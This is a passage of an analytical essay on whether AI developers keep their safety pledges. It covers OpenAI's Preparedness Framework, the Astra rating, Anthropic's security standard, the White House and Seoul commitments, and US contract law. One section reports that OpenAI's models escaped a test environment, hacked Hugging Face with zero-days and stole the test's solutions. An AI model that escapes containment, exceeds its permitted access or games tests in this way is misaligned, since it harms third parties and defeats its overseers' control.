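However, no court was bound to reason this way, because these are rules for interpreting contracts, and OpenAI had no agreement with anyone that would have let them insist on a particular reading of its framework. No one had brought the question before a judge, either. In a case under SB 53, a court would decide whether a company had followed a document that the statute required it to follow. The court might borrow the contract rules, since they are mostly common sense about language, but it could also give more weight to the statute's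 purpose or the company's expertise.

In the meantime, OpenAI interprets the framework itself. The text gives the Safety Advisory Group the final say when it is unclear whether a model is covered. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without it.

### Had the Hugging Face models reached "Critical"?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's database. The models used zero-days (security flaws unknown to the software's makers) and also entered four accounts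 on other services.

California later sued OpenAI over its handling of such tests. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI wrote that its own security team discovered the activity, and that Hugging Face had already begun to contain it when the companies made contact. But the state alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it.

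Safety experts soon asked whether the models had passed the "Critical" threshold, the highest in the Preparedness Framework. A model can meet the cyber version of this threshold in either of two ways:

- With no human help, it can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" by finding and building working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels".
- Starting from no more than a general goal, it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

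The consequence is unusually blunt. OpenAI undertook to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards fit for the Critical level.

Nolan (2026) collected the rival readings in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines*. Calvin thought it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the same conclusion, but that the phrase "of all severity levels" might let OpenAI argue otherwise. It was unclear whether the flaws in this incident were serious enough, and a model might also have to show that it could exploit the most serious kind, such as a flaw that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

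On one reading, the phrase requires the model to be able to produce exploits at every severity level, including the most severe. On another, an exploit of any severity is enough. The second reading seems less natural, because it would make the words nearly pointless. The requirement also covers "many" hardened critical systems, and a break-in at one company is weak evidence that a model can exploit many. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on the 2025 text, said that the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high".

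The argument over severity matters less than it seems, because the phrase does not appear in the alternative about end-to-end attacks. The models had a general goal, to do well on a test of hacking, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Two OpenAI statements bear on whether their strategy was "novel". Its description of the risk gave operations "involving novel zero-days" as an example, and after the incident it wrote that advanced models could "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems". The remaining question is whether the targets were "hardened", a word the framework does not define. OpenAI had described its test environment as "highly isolated", which makes it harder to argue that at least this target was not hardened.

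The threshold concerns what a model can do, and the framework calls for measuring this on versions that almost never refuse, so OpenAI would not help its case much by pointing out that it had weakened the models' refusals for the test. CyberScoop quoted a later finding from OpenAI's technical report that the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings used in ChatGPT. This is reassuring about the released product, but it has little bearing on the rating because it does not affect how capable the models are.

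OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the threshold, but promised to review the incident under the framework after completing its investigation. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, listed GPT-5.6 Sol among the models it had assessed as High rather than Critical. The company did not rate the prototype in that post or in its two others on the subject that summer. By then it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and said that it had never meant to release it. CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

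### What OpenAI did about the halt

In the same 7 August post, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for another model, Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks, including one that gave it full control of the operating system.

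This decision is some evidence of how OpenAI reads its own threshold. Control of an operating system is close to the severe case that Johnston had in mind. However, the threshold uses the word "many", and there are few published examples of real systems. OpenAI did not explain by which of the two routes Astra had met the threshold. It also dropped the words "of all severity levels" when it paraphrased the threshold in plainer language.

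OpenAI did hold back a good deal of work. On 7 August it paused activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, and four days later it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra in early September, with tighter limits on the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

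Whether this amounted to the promised halt depends partly on when the duty to halt began. In February, OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as enough to apply the High safeguards. If the same approach applied to Critical, the duty began on 7 August, and OpenAI continued some Astra development after that date. If the duty began only with the formal rating on 1 September, OpenAI could argue that it had already specified the necessary standards and that no halt was ever due. OpenAI chose the date of the formal rating, so under the second reading it could avoid a halt by finishing its standards before it announced the result.

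The word "specified" also favors the company, because it does not clearly require OpenAI to publish a Critical standard or to have put one fully into practice. In August OpenAI described its new controls in general terms, including stronger isolation of its test systems and a target of raising alerts within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. An outsider could confirm that OpenAI had announced these measures but not whether they met a Critical standard, because the framework did not contain one. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It rated Astra under the old text. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewrite was still in progress.

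The most favourable account of OpenAI's conduct is that it made real sacrifices to slow down and built safeguards as it went, which was roughly the framework's purpose. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI wrote that Critical models need safeguards "during development", which implies that some development continues. But someone who read "halt further development" literally in 2025 would probably have expected something closer to a complete stop.

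### Did OpenAI have to publish its risk tiers?

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more violations, this time of its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document, published in May, states that it is the company's framework for the purposes of SB 53. The relevant clause reads in part: "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". OpenAI also promises to "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

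Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Each system card reported results under the Preparedness Framework instead of assigning a risk tier. The Midas Project argued that the missing assessments were required, and that the lack of one for loss of control was especially serious after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI answered that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation of our approach" and that the newer document explains how those practices fit the law. It said it was "confident" that it had complied.

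How much was missing depends on the category, because some of the tiers repeat the older framework's thresholds almost word for word.

| Risk category | Closest match in the Preparedness Framework | State of the tiers in the newer document |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Tier 2 matches "High" and Tier 3 matches "Critical" | Three defined tiers |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Tiers 2 and 3 match "High" and "Critical" for biology and chemistry | Three defined tiers, with little on nuclear or radiological threats |
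| Harmful manipulation | None | No separate tiers defined; OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" |
| Loss of control | Partial, through the thresholds for AI self-improvement | Three defined tiers, mostly "exploratory" |

A reader who knows that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity can infer that it belongs in Tier 3, so that omission mostly leaves out a label. OpenAI had not defined tiers for harmful manipulation, so it could hardly have assigned one. The complaint is strongest on loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of that risk, and it defined three tiers for it, but a reader cannot infer the result from a cyber or biology rating.

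OpenAI has two possible defences, depending on whether it assigned the tiers. If it assigned them internally but did not publish them, it would not have broken the clauses on estimating and reviewing risk, which describe what OpenAI does when it assesses a model and do not mention publication. But SB 53 separately requires developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their frameworks, and it is doubtful that a summary can leave out the conclusion. If OpenAI did not assign the tiers, it could say it judged that doing so was not "appropriate and practicable". That wording gives it a good deal of discretion, but it would be hard to explain why an estimate was impracticable for a risk that the company says it currently estimates.

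OpenAI's public answer did not make clear which of these had happened, so an outsider can show that the tiers are missing from the system cards but not that OpenAI failed to follow its framework. No court has ruled on the allegation.

### Anthropic's change to its security standard

The dispute over Anthropic's security standard for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, was different because both versions of the text were fairly clear. Anthropic removed "sophisticated insiders" from the standard on 14 May 2025 and first applied it on 22 May, to Claude Opus 4.

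The dispute was over whether Anthropic had corrected an excessive standard, as it maintained, or lowered one it could not meet in time. Both could be true, since a company may not discover that a requirement is excessive until it tries to meet it.

Several facts would help to decide between them: how many employees fell within the exception, whether Anthropic's security already met the old standard on 14 May, and when the company first considered the amendment. Neither policy contains this information. The three contract rules would not have helped much either, because they are for interpreting a text, and the critics objected that Anthropic had changed the text.

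The amendment took effect, and Anthropic treated the narrower standard as the one it had to meet. In one respect this was more open than what OpenAI did in February 2026. Anthropic changed its wording before relying on the new meaning, so readers could compare the two versions, while OpenAI left its clause unchanged and explained at the release what it had meant. But the timing also made compliance easier for Anthropic, because under the old text it would have had to show on 22 May that its security could stop sophisticated insiders, or else rely openly on the policy's allowance for interim measures.

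## Have developers done what they promised?

The disputes over wording each concerned a clause or two, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covered a whole document. It checked the 2023 White House commitments against what the companies had published about their own conduct. The average company scored 53%, a figure that needs a good deal of interpretation before it can be taken as evidence of a poor record.

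### The White House commitments, scored

The study covered 16 companies. Seven had signed in July 2023, eight more signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers broke the document's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text, and scored every company on all 30. A company got a point if it had published enough by the end of 2024 to show that it met the indicator. Otherwise it got zero, whether the evidence was weak or the researchers found none. They ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so each score depended on what the company had chosen to disclose.

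Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 points, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They attributed much of the initial disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments.

OpenAI scored highest at 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

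| Commitment | Number of indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking AI-made audio and images, or otherwise recording their origin | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping to address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
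| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The score for watermarking is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, still the highest for any commitment.

The figure for weight security is less certain, because the paper gives 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which has a score of zero in the text but full marks in the table. Weight security ranks last with either figure. Companies also have good reasons to keep quiet about it. The researchers accept this, but they point out that at least one company had disclosed enough to meet each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more.

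The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fitted the July group's existing practices better. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, seems to predict the scores better than the date of signing. Its six members all signed in July and averaged 74%. Inflection, the only other July signatory, scored 37%, below the September average. However, part of the members' advantage comes from the scoring method, because membership was the main evidence for some of the points on sharing information.

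### What the scores can show

Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero on another commitment may have kept it in private. The 53% average therefore does not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises.

The researchers also scored generously in places, giving credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta's partnerships with child safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

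The study also cannot show that the pledge caused any of the conduct. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had strong commercial reasons to do that anyway. Isolating the effect of signing would have required knowing what these companies were doing before they signed, or comparing them with similar companies that never signed.

The scorers also had to choose an interpretation wherever the text was vague. In one clause, companies promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks. For the indicator on sharing with governments, they required evidence that a company had shared non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, because they had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

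But all 16 companies belonged to the institute's consortium, and joining it is arguably a way to "work toward" sharing. If the researchers had counted membership, all 16 would have passed instead of two. The average for the whole information-sharing commitment would have risen from 53% to 75%, and the overall average by about three points. A stricter scorer might have required proof that a company had actually warned the government about a particular risk, not just agreed to allow access. The researchers' reading seems a sensible compromise, but the commitment's wording did not require it.

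The companies sometimes interpreted their commitments more loosely than the researchers did. Meta counted its public releases of information about its models as information sharing. The researchers did not, although Meta earned points for that commitment on other grounds. Salesforce cited a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, but did not specify that it covered AI systems, and the researchers denied it the point.

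Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

- Each should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it.
- Each should suit the company's role, since it makes little sense to ask a company that hardly develops models to secure their weights.
- Companies should have to report publicly on what they did, for example six months after signing.

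Tailored commitments and public tracking both have precedents. The White House's 2024 commitments on AI-made sexual images gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms. Anthropic keeps a public page that matches each of its commitments to its actions. The researchers praise the page but don't treat it as proof of compliance.

### OpenAI's 20% for superalignment

Numerical promises should be easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It promised to spend a fifth of the compute it had secured by then on this work, spread over four years. Compute means computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips.

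OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

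OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. That summer, after Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that it would continue to uphold it, NDTV reported. According to the letter, the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", rather than to one team.

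The original announcement gives this answer some support. In it, OpenAI called the team its main research bet on the problem and said it expected other teams to contribute. But the problem was how to align superintelligent systems, and "safety efforts" is a much wider category that could include filtering harmful answers out of ChatGPT.

The timing was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If the New Yorker's figure is right, the team received less than promised under either of the first two readings. Under the third, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver the full amount, so nobody could show a breach before then.

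An outsider would also need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since used for safety, but OpenAI does not appear to have published either figure. It may well have met the pledge on its own broad reading, because its computing capacity has grown so much that a fifth of the 2023 total would now be a small share. Sam Altman's restatement of the pledge in August 2024, reproduced by NDTV, was "at least 20% of the computing resources" with no mention of 2023, which is a far larger promise if taken literally.

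### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

In the White House commitments, Google and other companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a model card. In a model card, a developer describes a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests.

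Google said this was an "experimental" release, meant to gather feedback before the full launch, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It also said it had already tested the model for safety. It published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller one later that month. The model became generally available in June, so both cards were early by Google's own reading of its commitment.

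The commitment applies to significant public releases and does not use the word "experimental." A trial with a few hundred invited testers would arguably not be public, but Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers on the first day and to free users within a week. The "experimental" label described Google's plans for the model, not who could use it. The commitment's stated reason for the reports, that users should understand the systems they use, applies from the first day of use.

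Google's better defence is that the commitment requires a report for each release but sets no deadline. Publishing a report three weeks after release is late by the industry's usual practice, but it is harder to call that a breach of the text.

The argument widened in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which call for public transparency about how companies assess risks. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling those commitments and that its models go through rigorous safety checks. The Seoul text does not mention model cards or set a deadline for disclosures about individual models, so whether Google broke the commitments depends even more on what a reader thinks transparency requires.

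### xAI's missed date

The Seoul commitments did set a date for safety frameworks. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, gives it as 10 February 2025.

xAI published a draft that day. The draft covered only future models that were not yet in development, and xAI said that it planned to release a revised version within three months. That made the new date 10 May. The Midas Project pointed out soon afterwards that the date had passed and that xAI had not acknowledged it.

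xAI's final framework is dated 20 August 2025, 102 days late. During the delay, xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time. The company does not seem to have explained the delay publicly. It could perhaps argue that it had stated a plan and not made a promise, but the plan was to complete a framework it had promised for February. This is the only one of the three cases in which the facts were never in doubt, and xAI still faced little more than criticism.

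### The latest assessments

METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six Seoul signatories that have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It treats IBM and Samsung as partial cases, because IBM has only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework is for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the 20 signatories without a framework, probably because it included IBM and Samsung.

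The most recent check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June. It covers seven of the signatories and found that two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), had no published framework almost 16 months after the deadline. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give regulators a framework if their models pose systemic risks. It may therefore have a framework that the public cannot see, but it promised in Seoul to publish one.

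A company can meet the Seoul deadline with a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

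These scores rate the companies' written promises, not their conduct, and the researchers acknowledge that low marks may be natural in a young field. Their more worrying finding is that the wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. Most of the frameworks attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like pausing development.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly. Seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators and gave letter grades, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

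These grades are not rates of compliance, because they cover matters that many of the companies never made promises about, such as military work. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and two of its indicators are whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey. On the Seoul commitments alone, the index lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's rating relies on the company's own survey answer.

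The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative in place.

The retreat also makes compliance harder to measure, because a company cannot break a promise it has deleted. A scorer who used only Anthropic's current policy would find fewer demanding commitments to test than one who used the 2023 policy, and might give the company a better mark as a result. The institute's reviewers avoided this by marking companies down for the retreat itself, but this meant grading the quality of the promises as well as whether the companies kept them.

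## Is a public safety pledge a contract?

A public safety pledge, taken alone, is probably not a contract in US law. The main obstacle is that developers usually ask for nothing in return for their pledges. Vague wording is also an obstacle, though courts have fairly good tools for dealing with it. If xAI had owed its late safety framework to someone under a contract, that person could have asked a court for a remedy.

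US contract law consists mostly of state court decisions. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which the American Law Institute compiled to summarise them, has no legal force of its own, but judges often follow it. *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017) reproduces many of its sections. A contract normally requires a promise, an offer that somebody accepts, and consideration, which is what each side gives or promises in exchange. The terms must also be certain enough for a court to recognise a breach and remedy it.

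### Promises and offers

Under section 2 of the Restatement, a speaker makes a promise by showing that they intend to do some particular thing, or not to do it, in a way that justifies the listener in thinking they have made a commitment. The test is how a reasonable person would understand the words, whatever the speaker privately meant. Many safety pledges pass this test. For example, most readers would take OpenAI's undertaking to "halt further development" of a Critical model as a commitment.

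A promise can form a contract even if the speaker does not intend legal consequences, but under section 21, a speaker who makes clear that there should be none may prevent a contract from forming. The label "voluntary" probably doesn't make this clear, since people enter nearly all contracts voluntarily. "Morally binding", Trump's phrase for the September 2026 Accord, comes closer, because it suggests a contrast with "legally binding". The Accord's closing remark about perhaps codifying its steps some day would also be slightly odd if the signatories thought they had already taken on legal duties.

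An offer requires more than a promise. Under section 24, the person making it must show willingness to enter a bargain, in a way that leads someone else to understand that agreeing will conclude it. A company can make such an offer to the general public, as an English case from the influenza epidemic of the 1890s shows.

The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company sold a ball that puffed out carbolic acid powder. It advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using the ball three times a day for two weeks, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Mrs Carlill used the ball as directed, caught influenza and claimed the money. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), the judges Lindley, Bowen and Smith ruled for her.

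The judges rejected the company's argument that the advertisement was a "mere puff" because they thought the bank deposit showed otherwise. They also rejected the argument that nobody can make a contract with the whole world. The company had made an offer to the whole world, but it had contracts only with the people who did what the advertisement asked. The advertisement did not state how long the protection lasted, but Lindley thought a court could work out a reasonable period by asking a chemist about the ingredients and a doctor about their effects.

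But most advertisements are not offers. *Contracts Class Simulation* (Mark, 2024) reprints *Leonard v. Pepsico*, a 1999 decision about a commercial in which a teenager lands a Harrier fighter jet at his school. A caption priced the jet at 7,000,000 "Pepsi Points", which customers could collect from drinks or buy for ten cents each. John Leonard sent Pepsi 15 points, a cheque for about $700,000 to cover the rest, and an order for one jet.

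Judge Kimba Wood ruled for Pepsi. She noted that an advertisement can be an offer if it is "clear, definite, and explicit" and leaves nothing to negotiate, as when a shop advertised three fur coats at $1 each, first come, first served. Pepsi's commercial left the details to a catalogue, which did not include a jet. Wood also found that no reasonable person would have thought Pepsi was serious. An appeals court affirmed for substantially the same reasons, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

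Safety pledges are not jokes, and some are at least as definite as the smoke ball advertisement. But the smoke ball company asked its readers to do something, while a developer that announces it will test its models for dangerous abilities does not, so its readers have no way to accept. Wood drew the same line between rewards, which aim to induce a particular act, and ordinary advertising.

Even an offhand remark can be legally binding when the speaker asks for something in return. Wood's opinion describes a case in which the vice-president of a company that distributed punchboards, a kind of gambling game, told a state gambling commission that he would pay $100,000 to anyone who found a crooked one. He later repeated that he was serious. A former bartender produced two crooked boards, and the court enforced the offer.

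Bug bounties fit this pattern well, and a researcher who reports a qualifying flaw may have a good contract claim to the payment. A developer could put a safety pledge in the same form by offering, for example, $1 million to anyone who proved that it had released a model without the tests it promised. A successful claimant could then enforce the payment but could not force the developer to run the tests.

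### What does anyone give in exchange?

Most pledges probably fail for lack of consideration. Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts* sets out the rule in section 71 of the Restatement. The person making the promise must seek something in exchange for it, and the other person must give that thing in exchange for the promise. What is given can be an act, a decision not to act, or a return promise.

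What someone gives in return for a promise does not have to be worth much. In *Hamer v. Sidway*, an 1891 case that Verkerke reproduces, an uncle promised his nephew $5,000 if he gave up drinking, smoking, swearing and gambling at cards or billiards until he was 21. The nephew did, but the uncle's executor refused to pay, arguing that giving up these habits had only benefited the nephew. New York's highest court enforced the promise because the nephew had, at his uncle's request, given up things he had a legal right to do.

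Developers benefit from their safety pledges, which may win them customers, recruits and gentler treatment from regulators. But hoping for these benefits is different from bargaining for them. Verkerke quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes's warning against confusing consideration with motive. The judges in *Carlill* counted the company's extra sales as a benefit, but those sales came from an act the company had requested. A person who reads a safety framework and feels reassured has given the developer nothing it asked for. A separate rule, promissory estoppel, sometimes protects people who relied on a promise even when there was no bargain.

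A government could give something in exchange for a pledge. For example, an administration could promise to hold off on new rules for two years if developers tested their models. Holding off could count as consideration, provided the officials had authority to make the deal. Neither the 2023 White House commitments nor the Accord appears to include such a promise.

Perhaps the best argument that a joint pledge is a contract is that the companies may have exchanged promises with one another. A developer worried about careless rivals has a reason to want their promises in return for its own. But the Accord's phrase "each of our companies are committed to doing this" reads more like several separate declarations than an exchange. Even if the pledge were a contract, only the other signatories could sue, and they might not want a court to look closely at their own compliance. Antitrust law gives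 competitors another reason to be wary of any binding agreement to hold back products.

### Terms a court could enforce

Section 33 requires terms that allow a court to identify a breach and choose an appropriate remedy. A court could easily identify a breach of the agreement to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. A breach of a promise of "robust" controls is harder to identify, although a court could look at what careful developers do. Under the same section, open terms may also be evidence that the speaker never meant to make an offer.

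The remedy is often a bigger problem than the wording. Damages for breach of contract normally put the claimant in the position they would have been in if the other side had performed. For Mrs Carlill that meant £100. A member of the public who learns that a developer skipped a test has usually lost nothing that a court can measure, at least until the model causes harm.

Courts can order a company to keep a promise when money would be an inadequate remedy, and safety pledges seem well suited to such orders. But judges are reluctant to make orders they would have to supervise for a long time. An order to hire an auditor would be fairly easy to supervise, whereas an order to keep controls "robust" for the next five years could require the judge to act much like a regulator.

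### Three promises to pause

An illusory promise has the form of a promise but leaves the speaker free not to perform. Under section 77 of the Restatement, it generally cannot serve as consideration, because the speaker has given up nothing. The difference between an illusory promise and a flexible one is easiest to see in an actual bargain. Suppose a hospital pays for access to a developer's models, and their contract includes a sentence about pausing.

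Even a sentence such as "We will pause training if we judge it necessary" may have legal force. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (Spence, 1958), the California Supreme Court upheld a contract with a similar clause. Peter Mattei, a property developer, agreed to buy Amelia Hopper's land for $57,500, on condition that he obtained leases "satisfactory to the purchaser" for a shopping centre he planned next door. Hopper pulled out, and the trial court agreed with her that Mattei had never bound himself. The Supreme Court reversed because Mattei had to judge the leases in good faith. His promise would have been illusory only if he could withdraw "at his own unrestricted pleasure".

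Spence described two standards for such clauses. If a clause concerns commercial quality or mechanical fitness, a court considers whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it concerns taste or judgment, the court considers only whether the person's view is honest. The honesty standard applied to the leases because they involved so many factors, including rents, restrictions and the tenants' finances.

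A court would probably judge a decision about pausing training by whether the developer made it honestly, since the decision depends on test results, likely misuse and the quality of the safeguards. The hospital would therefore have to show that the developer did not honestly believe a pause was unnecessary, not just that the developer was wrong. The case might depend on internal messages. If managers thought a pause was necessary but continued training because pausing would cost too much, the developer would have broken its promise.

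"We will pause if the model fails the test" leaves the developer less discretion, because the result is not just its opinion. The developer could still try to avoid a bad result by never running the test. LexPlug's case summary *Fry v. George Elkins Co* describes a similar manoeuvre by a buyer whose purchase depended on his getting a loan. After changing his mind about buying, he applied only to banks that were likely to refuse him and ignored a lender that was ready to agree. The court found that he had breached his duty to make a good faith effort.

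By similar reasoning, a developer that kept postponing a test to avoid failing it would probably be in breach. If the developer instead ran a test that was easier than the hospital expected, the case would be much harder to decide, unless the contract named the test.

The weakest of the three is "We will pause unless we change this policy". If the developer can change the policy at any time, for any reason and without notice, it can avoid pausing by changing the policy first, so it has promised nothing. With even a short notice period, the developer would have to pause at least until the period ended.

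A promise that leaves a choice between two real obligations is not illusory either. *Sec 43 Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option*, part of an older legal treatise, explains that someone may promise to do one of several things and keep the right to choose which, but that damages for breach depend on the least valuable option. A developer that promised the hospital to "pause or publish our reasons for continuing" would therefore owe it something, though perhaps only the published reasons.

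### How far implied duties go

Courts sometimes add an obligation that the parties left out. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon, a fashion designer, gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to sell her endorsements in return for half the profits. She then endorsed products without him, and when he sued, she argued that he had never promised to do any work. Cardozo (1917) held in *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* that Wood had implicitly promised to make reasonable efforts. For at least a year she could not sell endorsements through anyone else, and her only pay was a share of what Wood brought in, so the arrangement made little sense unless he had to try. Three of the seven judges dissented.

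A customer might use the same argument against a developer. Suppose the hospital's contract entitles it to the results of "any safety tests" but does not clearly require the developer to run them. If the hospital had paid extra for those results, or had agreed to use no other supplier, a court might well find an implied duty to make reasonable efforts to test.

Members of the public could not use the argument this way. Cardozo supplied a missing term to make an existing exchange work, and a published pledge normally involves no exchange. The California Supreme Court has described good faith as a duty implied in every contract, so a claimant needs a contract first. Even with a contract, judges generally refuse to use implied good faith to override an express term. If the contract clearly allows the developer to release a model before finishing its tests, the hospital could not rely on good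 faith to stop the release.

### When may a company end its own policy?

The leading California case on ending a standing policy was about layoffs. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell announced that it would retrain and reassign managers if it eliminated their jobs. It said it would maintain the policy as long as nothing happened that would "materially affect Pacific Bell's business plan achievement". In January 1990 it warned managers that the policy might not survive, and in October 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following April. Sixty former managers sued. The 52 who had signed releases lost, leaving eight. Pacific Bell argued that it could end the policy whether or not its business had changed in the way the policy described, and it chose not to try to prove such a change.

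In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (Chin, 2000), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for the company. Both sides accepted that the policy had become a contract, because the managers had responded to it by continuing to work. The majority held that a company may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits, such as pension rights. The company does not have to offer employees anything extra, and they accept the new terms by continuing to work. The federal appeals court that had referred the question to California later applied the answer in the company's favour in its own *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* opinion.

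The managers had objected that a promise the company could cancel was illusory. Chin agreed that an unlimited power to cancel would make the promise illusory, but thought that limits such as fairness and reasonable notice were enough to prevent this. Pacific Bell also had to follow the policy while it was in force.

If a safety framework were a contract, a developer could amend it, as Anthropic did with its security standard in May 2025, subject to the rules on time and notice. But the developer could not leave the text in place and disregard it, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex.

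The judges disagreed most sharply about the "so long as" clause. The majority thought that nobody could reasonably measure whether a change had materially affected the business plan, so the clause did not fix how long the policy would last. Chief Justice George, who dissented with two colleagues, doubted this of a large company that had to report its finances to shareholders. When Pacific Bell explained the policy to managers, it assured them that the phrase was not an "easy out" and referred to a serious financial situation. The company had conceded that no such situation had arisen. George thought the ruling held the company to its promise only for as long as it wanted to keep it.

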